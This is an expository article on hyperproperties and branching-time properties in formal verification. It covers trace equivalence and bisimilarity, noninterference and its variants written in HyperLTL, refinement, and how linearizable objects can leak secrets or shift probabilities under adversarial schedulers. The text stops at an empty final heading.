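# Hyperproperties and branching-time properties: where values that concern more than one course of events belong

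## What does it mean for a value to concern more than one course of events?

Hyperproperties and branching-time properties are two classes of requirement in computer science that concern more than one course of events. An engineer can check an ordinary requirement against one course of events at a time. For example, any single lift journey either obeys or breaks the rule that a lift must never move with its doors open. A hyperproperty is a condition on the whole set of courses of events that a system can produce. A branching-time property is a condition on which futures stay open at each point. Finkbeiner (2023), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, lists information flow, knowledge and robustness among the concepts that nobody can judge from individual executions of a system. Some things that people value outside computing also depend on more than one course of events.

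A woman keeps a diary in a locked drawer that nobody else opens. She writes until midnight after a bad day and puts the lamp out at ten after a good one, so a neighbour who sees the lamp burning at midnight knows that the entry describes a bad day. If she instead burned the lamp until midnight every night, the events of any one bad evening would be the same, but the neighbour would learn nothing. Her privacy therefore depends on what the neighbour would have seen after a different sort of day.

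In a village raffle, for example, the organiser reads out Ann's name and she collects the hamper. These events are the same whether the organiser drew her ticket from a well-mixed drum or meant her to win all along. But Ben had as good a chance as Ann in the first case, and next to none in the second.

Finally, a night porter sits at his desk until six in the morning and never goes near the back door. The door is open on Monday night, but on Tuesday the manager has locked it. The porter does the same things on both nights, but on Tuesday he could not have left that way, and he may reasonably mind that even if he never wanted to leave.

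### States, runs and traces

To say exactly what differs in these cases takes a model. The usual one is a state diagram, known formally as a Kripke structure. A state is one situation the system can be in, arrows lead from it to the situations that may come next, and a label lists the facts that the model records as true or visible there. Here is the raffle, with an organiser who often skips the drum:

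| State | Label | Next state (probability) |
|---|---|---|
| start | tickets sold | a (0.1), b (0.1), h (0.8) |
| a: the drum yields Ann's ticket | Ann wins | a (1) |
| b: the drum yields Ben's ticket | Ben wins | b (1) |
| h: the organiser just gives Ann the prize | Ann wins | h (1) |

States a and h are different situations with the same label because this model records who won, not how. The last three states loop back to themselves so that every run can go on forever. *The linear-hyper-branching spectrum of temporal logics* (Finkbeiner and Rabe, 2014) also requires every state to have a successor.

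A run, which much of the literature calls a path, is an endless sequence of states that begins at the start and follows the arrows. The raffle has three runs, one settling in each of a, b and h. The trace of a run is the sequence of labels along it. The three runs yield only two traces, "tickets sold, Ann wins, Ann wins, …" and "tickets sold, Ben wins, Ben wins, …". The trace set contains all the traces the system can produce from its start, here these two. The trace distribution is the trace set together with the probability of each trace, here 0.9 for Ann's and 0.1 for Ben's.

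If we remove state h and the drum picks each ticket with probability 0.5, the trace set stays the same and only the distribution changes. So we can't tell whether the draw was fair from a single trace or from the trace set alone.

In *Hyperproperties*, which set out the general theory of hyperproperties, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) give the example of a one-second limit on a service's mean response time over all its runs. By their explanation, a service may have very slow runs as long as they are rare. But their formula averages over a set of response times, in which each value counts once however often it occurs. Frequency matters only if the model records it, and later in the paper, they show how to write the transition probabilities into the states.

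### Always, eventually, next

Logicians use temporal operators to describe when things are true in a trace. "Next p" (written X p) holds at a position in a trace if p is true one step later. "Eventually p" (F p) holds if p is true at that position or a later one, and "always p" (G p) holds if p is true there and at every later position. The operators can be nested in a single formula, such as "always, if a coin goes in, then eventually a drink comes out." Linear temporal logic (LTL) consists of formulas built this way, with one more operator, "until". A system satisfies an LTL formula when every one of its traces does.

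The path quantifiers "on all paths" (A) and "on some path" (E) add a second kind of vocabulary. They describe a state by ranging over the runs that continue from it. "On some path, eventually Ben wins" is true at the start of the raffle but false in state a, though Ann's trace does not show that this possibility has been lost. Farzan (2020), in *Computational Tree Logic (CTL)*, reads EF p as saying that p "holds potentially" and AF p as saying that p "is inevitable". In the raffle, it is inevitable that somebody wins, while a win for Ben is only potential.

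In computation tree logic, or CTL, each temporal operator must come directly after a path quantifier. CTL formulas can also be nested, and one nested formula matters a good deal for options. AG EF p reads "on all paths, always, on some path, eventually p", which means that from every state the system can reach, some continuation leads to p. Farzan's example is a system that can return to its initial state from any state it reaches. The porter's interest in the back door has the same form, at least during his shift: at each moment of the night, there should be some continuation in which he leaves through it. The richer logic CTL* lets path quantifiers and temporal operators combine freely.

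### Two machines with the same traces

If the manager locked the back door every night, no trace would show a porter leaving by it, and the loss of that option could be detected from the trace set alone. The loss is harder to detect if the manager locks the door only on some nights. The trace set then contains nights when the porter goes out and nights when he stays in, just as it would if the door were never locked. If the labels do not record the lock, a night when the porter stays in produces the same trace whether the door is locked or unlocked.

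The textbook example is a pair of drinks machines. The late machine takes a coin and then lets the customer choose tea or coffee. The early machine fixes which drink it will serve as the coin goes in.

```
Late machine:    idle → coin  → tea    → idle
                        coin  → coffee → idle

Early machine:   idle → coin1 → tea    → idle
                 idle → coin2 → coffee → idle
```

The states coin1 and coin2 both carry the label "coin". Two systems are trace-equivalent when they have the same set of traces. These two machines are trace-equivalent because the traces of each are all the sequences that repeat idle, coin, drink, where each drink can be either tea or coffee. Baier and Katoen prove in *Principles of Model Checking* (2008) that two systems are trace-equivalent exactly when they satisfy the same conditions on single traces. So no condition on single traces, such as the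 rule about the lift doors, can distinguish the two machines.

A customer who wants coffee can tell the two machines apart. After she inserts her coin, the late machine can still give her coffee, but the early machine may only be able to give her tea. Bisimilarity is the relation that captures this difference. Two systems are bisimilar if we can pair their states so that the two starting states form a pair, paired states carry the same label, and whenever either state in a pair can take a step, the other can take a step such that the resulting states also form a pair.

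The early and late machines are not bisimilar. If they were, their idle states would have to form a pair. From idle, the early machine can go to coin1, and the late machine can match that step only by going to its one coin state, so those two states would have to form a pair as well. Their labels agree, but the late machine can then go to coffee, while coin1 leads only to tea. Pairing the coin state with coin2 instead would not help, because the pairing has to match every step the early machine can take, including the one to coin1. Coin2 would also fail, because it has no step to tea.

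Every step of the early machine has a counterpart in the late machine throughout, but the late machine's open choice has none in the early machine.

*Principles of Model Checking* describes a method called partition refinement, which lets a computer reach the same conclusion without guessing at pairs. It begins by grouping all states with the same label, which here puts the three coin states together. It then splits any group whose members differ in which groups they can reach in one step. The late machine's coin state can reach both the tea group and the coffee group, while coin1 can reach only the tea group and coin2 only the coffee group, so the group of coin states splits into three. This causes the two idle states to be separated as well, and since these are the starting states, the systems are not bisimilar. For a given set of labels, the method's running time grows only slightly faster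 than the number of arrows. Checking trace equivalence is much harder in general, because the problem is PSPACE-complete and nobody knows an efficient algorithm for such problems.

A CTL formula can express the difference: "on all paths, always, if the coin is in, then on some path tea comes next and on some path coffee comes next". The late machine satisfies it and the early machine does not. Finkbeiner and Rabe use a formula of the same kind to distinguish an equally small trace-equivalent pair.

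Baier and Katoen discuss a similar pair of machines, for soda and beer, and point out that the customer has no control over the drink in either, since each machine picks at random or by some rule of its own. The two machines still differ in when the drink is settled, and bisimilarity is sensitive only to that timing. Whether an open branch is useful to the customer depends on whether she or the machine decides which way it goes, and a plain state diagram doesn't show who decides.

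Trace equivalence and bisimilarity are two of several ways to decide when two systems count as the same. *The Linear Time – Branching Time Spectrum* (van Glabbeek, 1990) compares eleven such relations from the literature for a simple class of systems. Trace equivalence is the coarsest, meaning it treats the most systems as alike, and bisimilarity is the finest. Van Glabbeek did not think theory could pick out the true one, because which aspects of behaviour matter depends on where a system will run and what its user cares about. The two ends of the range are enough for sorting values into classes.

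### A test for sorting properties

Bisimilar systems always have the same trace set, but systems with the same trace set need not be bisimilar, as the drinks machines show. We can therefore ask three questions of any property, in order, stopping at the first yes.

1. Can one judge it trace by trace? That is, is there a fixed collection of acceptable traces such that a system has the property exactly when all its traces belong to the collection? Then it is a trace property.
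2. Do trace-equivalent systems always agree on it? Then it is a hyperproperty, because the trace set fixes the answer.
3. Do bisimilar systems always agree on it, even though some trace-equivalent systems do not? Then it needs branching time.

Every trace property is also a hyperproperty, since the trace set determines whether all traces are acceptable. The test assigns each property to the smallest class that contains it. Some properties fail all three questions because they concern how someone drew the diagram rather than what the system does. "Has exactly four states" is an example, since adding a second, identical coin state to the late machine produces a bisimilar machine with five states.

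For the diary, the answer to the first question is no. Suppose there were a collection of acceptable traces for "the lamp reveals nothing about the day". A woman who always stops at midnight reveals nothing, so the collection must contain "bad day, midnight". It must also contain "good day, ten", because a woman who always stops at ten reveals nothing either. But the woman in the example produces exactly these two traces, and her lamp does reveal what kind of day she had, so no such collection exists. The answer to the second question is yes, since anyone with the full trace set can check whether the lamp varies with the day. Her privacy is therefore a hyperproperty, closely related to noninterference, the requirement that secret inputs make no difference to what an outside observer sees.

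For the raffle, the second question must compare trace distributions instead of trace sets, and the answer is then yes again. We have to go on to the third question for the porter's door, when a manager locks it only on some evenings, and for the wish to have both drinks still available after the coin is inserted.

The third question applies to the logics. Finkbeiner and Rabe call a logic linear-time if its formulas can distinguish two systems exactly when their trace sets differ, as LTL's can. They call CTL and CTL* branching-time because their formulas can distinguish some trace-equivalent systems but no bisimilar ones. The lecture slides *Bisimulation and CTL∗ Model checking* also state the converse, that systems satisfying the same CTL formulas are bisimilar. CTL can therefore distinguish any two systems that are not bisimilar, at least when the systems are finite.

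The result of the test depends on the labels. Van Glabbeek treats two activities as the same action whenever they are indistinguishable at the chosen level of abstraction, and labelling states involves the same kind of choice. If a small light on the early machine shows which drink is coming, and the model records it, the machine's traces become "coin with tea light, tea" and "coin with coffee light, coffee". The late machine has no such traces, so the two trace sets differ. If the model instead records both tea and coffee as "drink", the machines become bisimilar and the model no longer captures the customer's complaint. Richer labels can move a property from the branching-time class into the hyperproperties, by a construction proved later.

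## What is a hyperproperty, and how does noninterference work as one?

The diarist's privacy is a hyperproperty. Clarkson and Schneider published the formal definition of hyperproperties at a conference in 2008 and in a journal in 2010. The definition depends on the difference between a subset and an element, which a very small program can illustrate.

The program holds a secret bit h, which may be 0 or 1, and prints a public bit o. An observer sees o but never h. There are three versions:

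| Program | What it prints | Trace set, as pairs (h, o) |
|---|---|---|
| constant | 0 | (0, 0), (1, 0) |
| copying | h | (0, 0), (1, 1) |
| coin-flipping | h or not-h, chosen at random | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 1) |

Every run begins in a start state with a blank label, then moves to a state whose label records h and o, and stays there forever. The pair of bits (h, o) therefore identifies a trace. For example, (1, 0) is the trace in which h is 1 and o is 0 at every step after the start.

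### Subsets and elements

Formally, a trace property is the set of traces it permits, and a system with trace set T satisfies the trace property P if T is a subset of P. For the four traces above, the property "o is never 1" is the set {(0, 0), (1, 0)}. The constant program satisfies this property, but the copying program violates it because its trace (1, 1) is not in the set.

A hyperproperty H is a set of trace sets, and a system satisfies H if its trace set T is an element of H. *Logics for Context-free Hyperproperties* (2026) draws the contrast in the same terms. H is in effect a list of acceptable systems. The list for "the observer learns nothing about h" includes {(0, 0), (1, 0)} but not {(0, 0), (1, 1)}, although both contain the trace (0, 0).

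A trace property is not itself a hyperproperty, because it is a set of traces rather than a set of sets of traces. Clarkson and Schneider define an operation, the lift, that turns a trace property P into a hyperproperty satisfied by exactly the same systems. A system satisfies P when its trace set is a subset of P, so the lift must contain every subset of P and nothing else. For example, "O is never 1" lifts to the collection of {(0, 0)}, {(1, 0)}, {(0, 0), (1, 0)} and the empty set. The empty set corresponds to no system, because every system has at least one trace.

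Most hyperproperties are not lifts of trace properties. If there are only four possible traces, there are 16 trace properties and 15 non-empty sets of traces. A hyperproperty can accept or reject each of these sets independently, so there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 requirements on a system, of which only 16 are lifts.

Any condition on a trace set is a hyperproperty under this definition, so we learn little about a requirement by calling it one. Before the idea had this name, McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets Closed Under Selective Interleaving Functions*, described a family of confidentiality requirements as sets of trace sets while working out which of them still hold when engineers join two systems.

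### Deleting the secret user's commands

Goguen and Meseguer (1982) introduced noninterference, the best-known hyperproperty, in *Security Policies and Security Models*. They wanted to state what a secure system must achieve separately from how it does so. Most earlier work had described security through access control, or rules about who may read or write what. Rushby (1992) points out in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* that it is easy to build a system that obeys such rules exactly and is still obviously insecure.

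To test whether secret users interfere with a public user, Goguen and Meseguer model a system as a state machine with several users. One function takes the current state, a user and a command, and gives the next state. Another takes a state and a user, and gives what that user sees. Because both are functions, the machine is deterministic, so the same commands in the same order always lead to the same state and the same view.

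1. Take a sequence of commands, each marked with the user who gives it. Run it from the initial state and note what the public user sees at the end.
2. Delete every command that a secret user gave, and keep the others in order. Later authors call this step purging.
3. Run the shortened sequence from the same initial state and note what the public user sees.
4. Compare the two views. The secret users do not interfere with the public user if the views agree for every possible sequence.

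If w stands for a sequence of commands and u for a public user, the requirement is a single equation that must hold for all w and u:

```
view(w, u) = view(purge(w), u)
```

To apply this to the secret bit, suppose h starts at 0, the secret user has a command "set" that changes it to 1, and the public user has a command "run" that prints o on her screen. In the copying program, the sequence "set, run" prints 1. Purging the secret user's command leaves "run", which prints 0, so the secret user interferes. In the constant program, "run" always prints 0, so purging never changes what the public user sees, and the secret user does not interfere.

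Rushby suggests thinking of the public user's last command as an experiment. The user looks at the output and tries to work out whether anybody with secret access has been active. The system is secure if no such experiment can distinguish the full history from the purged one.

If the equation holds, the public user also can't tell which of two secret things happened, even though the equation compares secret activity only with no secret activity. If two sequences differ only in their secret commands, purging turns both into the same sequence. Each gives the public user the same view as that purged sequence, so the two views are the same.

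Goguen and Meseguer apply the definition to commands as well as to users. Suppose the commands that create, write, modify or delete a file must not interfere with a user. Then nothing anyone does with those commands can change what she reads from the file, and if the file did not exist at the start, the system will always report to her that it doesn't exist. Goguen and Meseguer express the military scheme of clearance levels as a set of such requirements, in which users at or above one level must not interfere with users at or below any lower level.

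In Clarkson and Schneider's version, noninterference is a set of trace sets. A trace set belongs to noninterference if a deterministic state machine produces it and if, for every trace in the set, the set also contains a trace with the same public events and no secret inputs. So whether a system may have one trace depends on whether it has another.

The definition does not apply to the coin-flipping program. After "set, run" the screen may show 0 or 1, so the public user has no single view to compare with the purged one.

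### HyperLTL

Comparisons between traces need a notation in which several traces can appear at once. An LTL formula cannot do this, since "o is true" always concerns the one trace under consideration. Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, introduced HyperLTL for the purpose. Its grammar is short:

```
formula ::= ∀s. formula | ∃s. formula | body
body    ::= a_s | ¬body | body ∨ body | X body | body U body
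```

The quantifiers ∀s ("for every trace s") and ∃s ("for some trace s") range over the system's trace set, and all of them come at the front of the formula. Each fact in the body is labeled with a trace, so o_s means that o is 1 on trace s at the current position. The temporal operators are those of LTL, with U for "until" and with F and G defined from the others. They move along all the chosen traces in step, so X refers to the next position on every trace, and G (o_s ↔ o_t) means that s and t have the same output at every position.

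The formulas never mention states. Two trace-equivalent systems therefore satisfy the same HyperLTL formulas, and whatever a HyperLTL formula expresses is a hyperproperty.

Observational determinism is one of the simplest examples. It requires that any two runs with the same public input show the same public output, so that the system looks deterministic from outside. Finkbeiner writes it, for a public input l, as

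```
∀s. ∀t. (l_s ↔ l_t) → G (o_s ↔ o_t)
```

The secret-bit program takes no public input, so the condition before the arrow always holds and the formula requires all traces to agree on o. The constant program satisfies it. The copying program fails because the traces (0, 0) and (1, 1) disagree on o. The coin-flipping program also fails, because the traces (0, 0) and (0, 1) disagree on o even though they have the same secret.

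A formula over traces can test only what the labels record. Clarkson and colleagues give the example of a program that counts a secret number down to zero and does nothing else. Its public variables never change, so it is observationally deterministic, but anyone who times the program can work out the secret.

For deterministic machines, Goguen and Meseguer's requirement is closely related to observational determinism. Clarkson and colleagues translate the requirement into a HyperLTL formula that also begins with two universal quantifiers. The formula compares runs that differ by one secret command, and a chain of such comparisons connects any run to its purged version. It needs no existential quantifier, because a deterministic machine that accepts every command sequence has exactly one run for the purged sequence.

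### Why no trace property expresses observational determinism

Suppose a trace property P expresses observational determinism, so that a system's trace set is a subset of P exactly when the system is observationally deterministic. Take any trace t and a system that can produce only t. No two of its traces can differ, so the system is observationally deterministic. Its trace set {t} is therefore a subset of P, so t belongs to P.

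Since t could have been any trace, P contains every trace. Every system then satisfies P, including the copying program, which is not observationally deterministic. So P cannot exist.

The argument also works without one-trace systems. An engineer may only care about programs that accept both values of h, which rules out a program whose only trace is (0, 0), because its secret is never 1. As in the diary example, P must permit every trace of the program that always prints 0 and of the one that always prints 1. These include both traces of the copying program, so P permits that program too.

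The first version of the argument applies well beyond security. If every one-trace system meets a requirement and some larger system fails it, the requirement is not a trace property.

### When the same inputs can give different outputs

Goguen and Meseguer's definition covers only deterministic systems, and many real systems are not deterministic. *Observational Determinism for Concurrent Program Security* (Zdancewic and Myers, 2003) discusses programs with several threads running at once. The programming language leaves the order of their steps to a scheduler, so the same program can end differently on the same inputs. Clarkson and colleagues note that specifications also leave details open on purpose. A model of an unfinished design will allow several outcomes where the finished system has one.

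Once a sequence of commands can lead to several views, the equation between two views has to become something else. One option is to compare the ranges of possible views. Generalized noninterference, due to Daryl McCullough in the late 1980s, takes this route. It requires that the secret input of any run be compatible with the public behaviour of any other run:

```
∀r. ∀s. ∃t. G ((h_r ↔ h_t) ∧ (l_s ↔ l_t) ∧ (o_s ↔ o_t))
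```

For any traces r and s, there must be a trace t that combines the secret input of r with the public input and output of s. So an observer who sees the public output cannot rule out any secret input that the system accepts.

The constant program passes because both secrets occur with its only output. The copying program fails. If r is (1, 1) and s is (0, 0), the formula requires the trace (1, 0), which the program cannot produce. The coin-flipping program passes because it can produce all four combinations of secret and output.

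That last result also proves that generalized noninterference is not a trace property. A trace property that the coin-flipping program satisfies must permit all four traces. The copying program's traces are a subset of these, so it would satisfy the property too, but it violates generalized noninterference. McLean used an argument of this form, with a system that echoes secret input to public users. Because the copying program refines the coin-flipping program, the same pair shows that refinement can break generalized noninterference, a problem the next section discusses.

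Noninference, which McLean credits to Colin O'Halloran, stays closer to the idea of deletion. For every run there must be another run that looks the same to the public user and in which the secret input is a harmless dummy value. With 0 as the dummy, the formula is

```
∀s. ∃t. G (¬h_t ∧ (l_s ↔ l_t) ∧ (o_s ↔ o_t))
```

The constant program passes because (0, 0) looks the same as (1, 0). The copying program fails because (1, 1) has no counterpart (0, 1). The coin-flipping program has that counterpart and passes. The results so far are:

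| Requirement | Quantifiers | constant | copying | coin-flipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noninterference (1982) | ∀∀, for deterministic machines | holds | fails | does not apply |
| Observational determinism | ∀∀ | holds | fails | fails |
| Noninference | ∀∃ | holds | fails | holds |
| Generalized noninterference | ∀∀∃ | holds | fails | holds |

Noninference and generalized noninterference agree on all three programs, but they differ on a fourth, which prints 0 if h is 1 and a random bit if h is 0. Its traces are (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). Noninference holds because (1, 0) has the same public output as (0, 0) and the other two traces already have the dummy secret. Yet an observer who sees a 1 knows that h is 0. Generalized noninterference fails, as it should, because the trace (1, 1) is missing. McLean criticizes noninference more generally for letting the insertion of secret input influence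 public output.

He also found the original version too strict for some systems because it deletes secret outputs along with secret inputs. *A General Theory of Security Properties* (Zakinthinos and Lee, 1997) gives the example of a system that only copies all public events into a journal on a secret device. The system is secure because public users learn nothing about secret ones, but deleting the journal entries from one of its traces leaves a sequence that the system cannot produce. McLean's revised version, generalized noninference, deletes only the secret inputs. The formula above constrains secret inputs but not secret outputs, so it behaves like generalized noninference here.

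We can list every case for the secret-bit program. O₀ is the set of outputs that can occur when h is 0, and O₁ is the set that can occur when h is 1. Each set can be {0}, {1} or {0, 1}, so there are nine possible programs.

- Observational determinism requires O₀ and O₁ to be the same set with a single member, and two programs qualify.
- Generalized noninterference requires only that O₀ equal O₁, and three programs qualify.
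- Noninference requires O₁ to be a subset of O₀, and five programs qualify.

Each requirement in this small case implies the next one down the list. Zakinthinos and Lee prove part of this pattern for a much larger class of systems, those that can accept any input at any time. In that class, generalized noninterference implies generalized noninference, but the converse does not hold. *Checking Satisfiability of Hyperproperties using First-Order Logic* (2025) describes FOLHyper, a tool that partly automates such proofs. One HyperLTL formula implies another if no trace set satisfies both the first and the negation of the second, and FOLHyper searches for a proof of this by translating the formulas into first-order logic. It is the first tool that can prove such implications for formulas with any arrangement of quantifiers, though it cannot always succeed because the underlying problem is undecidable.

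### The coin-flipping program again

The coin-flipping program satisfies generalized noninterference but violates observational determinism, and which result is right depends on whether the coin is fair. If the program prints h with probability 0.5, the output carries no information about the secret. If it prints h with probability 0.9 and both secrets are equally likely beforehand, an observer who sees a 1 can be 90 percent sure that h is 1. The trace set is the same in both cases, so each definition gives the same result for the fair coin as for the biased one.

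Zdancewic and Myers regard the leak as a practical danger. In one example, three threads write to the same public variable. One writes "true", one writes "false" and one copies a secret. The possible final values are the same whatever the secret is, but if the scheduler tends to run the copying thread last, the public variable will usually end up holding the secret. They call this kind of attack a refinement attack. Their remedy is observational determinism, which they credit to McLean and to Bill Roscoe. Under it, the threads can still run in any order as long as the public user cannot see the difference.

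The drawback is that a fair coin fails the test too. Clarkson and Schneider give two reasons for tolerating some visible randomness. A scheduler does no harm if secrets cannot influence it, and designers often don't know the probabilities in their system, so a list of possible outcomes is the best model they have. For cases where the probabilities are known and can be compared directly, Clarkson and Schneider define probabilistic noninterference, which requires every public trace to have the same probability from any two starting states that look alike to the public user. For starting states that differ only in h, the coin-flipping program meets this requirement exactly when the coin is fair. Like the fairness of the raffle, probabilistic noninterference is a condition on the trace distribution.

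### What the quantifiers change

Observational determinism has only universal quantifiers, so it forbids certain pairs of traces. Adding a trace can violate it but can never restore it. Noninference and generalized noninterference have an existential quantifier after the universal ones, so they require certain traces to exist, and adding those traces can make them hold. For example, the copying program satisfies both once the traces (0, 1) and (1, 0) are added, even though it can still print its secret.

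The order of quantifiers also affects how hard it is to check a finite model. Finkbeiner's survey lists observational determinism among the easy cases, where the memory needed grows only with the logarithm of the model's size. Noninference and generalized noninterference each have one alternation, a switch between "for every" and "for some". Checking them is PSPACE-complete in the size of the model, as is checking trace equivalence. Each further alternation adds another exponential to the complexity.

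In 2014 Clarkson and colleagues did not know of any security policy that needed more than one alternation. Their prototype checked noninference, observational determinism and generalized noninterference on models of up to ten states in about ten seconds or less. *OmegaHyper* (2026) reports that most published benchmarks still have at most one alternation. Checking even one alternation takes a lot of computation, because the usual method has to build a product of several copies of the system and then complement an automaton made from them.

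## Which hyperproperties survive when one system replaces another?

Engineers often check one system and then run a different one, such as when they check a design and ship the finished program, or swap a library for a faster version. A trace property survives such a change if the new system has no traces that the old one lacked. Hyperproperties often need more, and how much more depends on the hyperproperty and on whether anything outside the system can react while it runs.

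### Systems with the same traces

If the new system has exactly the same trace set as the old one, every hyperproperty survives. A hyperproperty specifies which trace sets are acceptable, so two systems with the same trace set either both satisfy it or both violate it. Finkbeiner and Rabe prove that two systems satisfy the same HyperLTL formulas exactly when they are trace-equivalent.

Two systems with the same set of traces satisfy the same HyperLTL formulas, because those formulas never refer to states. For the converse, Finkbeiner and Rabe rely on LTL, which HyperLTL contains and whose formulas already distinguish any two systems with different trace sets. Suppose one finite system has a trace that another lacks. Then some such trace eventually repeats a fixed block of labels forever. An LTL formula can describe that trace exactly by listing its opening labels and stating that, from some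 point on, every label recurs after a fixed number of steps. The negation of this formula holds in the system without the trace and fails in the other.

The theorem concerns trace sets, so it does not protect conditions on the trace distribution, such as probabilistic noninterference.

A hyperproperty depends only on a system's set of traces, which also limits what it can detect. Finkbeiner and Rabe describe a system of three processes, in which process 1 stores a secret bit, process 2 outputs 0 and process 3 outputs 1. If the scheduler picks the next process at every step and process 1 goes first, the order of the outputs can depend on the secret. If the scheduler must instead fix the order before anything runs, the secret is safe, but the set of traces is the same. No HyperLTL formula therefore distinguishes the safe system from the leaky one, and the obvious formula, that all traces have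 the same output, is false for both. Distinguishing them requires a branching-time logic such as HyperCTL*.

### Removing traces

Programmers often start from a specification that leaves choices open and settle them one by one until a computer can run the result. Each step is a refinement, because it keeps some of the permitted traces and drops the rest.

Clarkson and Schneider give an example of a hyperproperty that refinement can break. Their system may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit h, and the choice is left open. The possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so the system satisfies generalized noninterference. A programmer may legitimately refine the system to always output h, but it then reveals the secret every time.

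In terms of trace sets, this is the step from the coin-flipping program to the copying program. It isn't rare, since all nine secret-bit programs refine the coin-flipping one and six of them violate generalized noninterference.

A hyperproperty H is subset-closed if removing traces can never break it:

```
if T ∈ H and T′ ⊆ T, then T′ ∈ H
```

Clarkson and Schneider show that ordinary refinement preserves exactly the subset-closed hyperproperties, which are those that still hold when traces are removed from a system that satisfies them. These include every lifted trace property and some others, such as observational determinism. Observational determinism only forbids certain pairs of traces, and removing traces cannot create a forbidden pair. The same argument covers every HyperLTL formula whose quantifiers are all universal.

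Generalized noninterference is not subset-closed, because a refinement may keep two traces and drop the third one that their presence requires.

Clarkson and Schneider also prove that all safety hyperproperties are subset-closed. A hyperproperty is a safety hyperproperty if every violation shows up in finitely many finite beginnings of traces, and neither extending those traces nor adding others can repair it. Suppose a system splits a secret into ten shares and must never, over all its runs, output all ten. Ten partial runs are enough to prove a breach. If a refined system contains such evidence, the original system contained it too and already broke the rule. Not every subset-closed hyperproperty is a safety hyperproperty. For example, "every request eventually gets an answer" is subset-closed, but no finite beginning of a trace can violate it.

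An engineer can therefore insist on a subset-closed requirement, as Zdancewic and Myers do with observational determinism, but this rules out harmless coin flips. The alternative is to allow fewer refinements. *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (2025) does this, starting from two conditions on single steps that together imply noninterference. First, if two states look alike to a user, they must still look alike after the same action. Second, an action that must not affect a user must leave her view unchanged. A refinement counts as security-preserving if each condition carries over from the abstract model to the concrete one.

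### Replacing one component of a larger program

The processes in a program usually share objects such as memory cells, queues and stacks. People who prove things about these programs like to assume the objects are atomic, meaning each operation happens in a single instant. Real implementations take several steps per operation, and other processes can take steps in between. The standard correctness condition is linearizability, which requires every operation to appear to take effect at one instant between its call and its return. A program can do nothing with a linearizable object that it couldn't also have done with the atomic one, so trace properties survive the replacement.

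Probabilities do not survive when one system replaces another, as Golab, Higham and Woelfel showed in *Linearizable Implementations Do Not Suffice for Randomized Distributed Computation* (2011). In one of their examples, a register (a shared memory cell) starts at 1. A writer writes 2, flips a fair coin, and then writes 0 or 2 depending on the result. A reader reads the register once. An adversary chooses whose step comes next, aiming to make the reader's value as low as possible on average.

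With an atomic register the adversary cannot get the average below 1. A read before both writes gives 1 and a read between them gives 2. A read after both gives 0 or 2 with equal probability.

Golab and colleagues then replace the register with a known linearizable implementation made of three bits, numbered 0, 1 and 2. The lowest bit that is on gives the value. To write a value, the writer turns on that bit and then turns off the lower ones. The reader scans upward to the first bit that is on, then scans back down and switches to any lower bit that has come on in the meantime. The adversary can now use this schedule:

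1. The reader scans up, finding bit 0 off and bit 1 on.
2. The writer takes all its steps, including the coin flip.
3. The reader scans down. If the writer's last value was 0, bit 0 is on and the reader returns 0. Otherwise it returns 1.

The average is now 1/2. Each run is fine on its own, because a result of 1 fits a read before both writes and a result of 0 fits a read after both. But the coin now determines the order after the read has begun. The adversary did not need to see the coin, since the schedule is the same either way.

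Their other example uses an array that a process can scan in one operation. One process writes 6, flips a coin and overwrites the 6 with 8 or −8. Another writes 2 and then 0, and a third adds up the values from a single scan. With atomic operations, an adversary that sees each coin flip immediately can lower the average sum to −1. A weaker adversary, which cannot intervene between a coin flip and the same process's next operation on a shared object, can lower it only to 0. With a well-known linearizable implementation, the weaker adversary can lower it to −2.

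Replacing an atomic object with a linearizable one can also leak secrets. Attiya and Enea (2019), in *Putting Strong Linearizability in Context*, describe a program in which two threads each push a number onto a shared stack, 0 and 1 respectively, and then each pop one. A third thread waits for these pushes, pushes 2 and then reads a secret bit. No scheduler can make the first thread's result always equal the secret if the stack is atomic, but a scheduler can do so with a certain linearizable stack. It lets both pops look up where the top of the stack is, then pauses them until the third thread has read the secret, so both pops will miss the 2. Whichever pop resumes first takes the 1 and leaves the 0 for the other, so the scheduler resumes the first thread's pop first if the secret is 1 and second if it is 0.

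### Why matching traces is not enough

In these programs, each scheduler yields its own set of traces, and the hyperproperty must hold for every such set. Linearizability guarantees that each trace of the new program was possible in the old one under some scheduler, but different traces may need different schedulers. In the register example, the run that returns 1 needs a scheduler that puts the read first, and the run that returns 0 needs one that puts it last. A single scheduler could produce both runs only if it had access to the result of the coin flip in advance.

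*Hyperproperty-Preserving Register Specifications (Extended Version)* (Lahav and Shoham, 2024) gives a small example in which replacing a register changes the probability of an outcome. One thread writes 1, writes 2 and then flips a coin that shows 1 or 2. Another thread reads the register once. With an atomic register, the value read matches the coin with probability 1/2, however the adversary schedules the steps. Suppose the replacement's read operation loads the memory cell twice and returns either value. The adversary can then schedule one load after each write, wait for the coin flip and pick the matching value, which raises the probability to 1.

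Just before the coin flip, the double-loading register can still return either 1 or 2. At that point, an atomic register has either already fixed its answer or must return 2. Much like the late and early drinks machines, the two registers differ in when they settle a choice.

A forward simulation rules out such differences. It is a relation that pairs states of the new component with states of the old one, starting with their two start states. For every step the new component can take from a paired state, the old one must have zero or more steps that contain the same calls and returns and lead to a state paired with the new component's next state. Only the new component's steps need a match, whereas bisimilarity requires matching in both directions. The double-loading register has no forward simulation to the atomic register because, once both writes are over, the atomic register has no state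 from which returning 1 and returning 2 are both possible.

Attiya and Enea define a condition called strong observational refinement. For every program and every scheduler with the new component, there must be a scheduler with the old component that gives the program exactly the same trace set. All hyperproperties then survive the replacement, because every trace set possible with the new component was already possible with the old one. They prove that this condition is equivalent to the existence of a forward simulation. A forward simulation matches each step of the new component with steps of the old one as the run unfolds, so the old component's scheduler can be built without knowing later coin flips.

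Golab and colleagues had already found the right condition for atomic objects, which they call strong linearizability. It requires a way to order the operations in every partial history so that, as the history grows, new operations are added only at the end of the order. A coin flip then can't change the order of earlier operations. They prove that this condition is sufficient, and in general necessary, to deny extra power to an adversary that sees every coin flip immediately. Attiya and Enea show that strong linearizability amounts to a forward simulation by the atomic object. Golab and colleagues found no counterpart for their weaker adversary. For some algorithms, replacing atomic counters with natural implementations built from certain common operations always gives that adversary more power.

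### Repairs and limits

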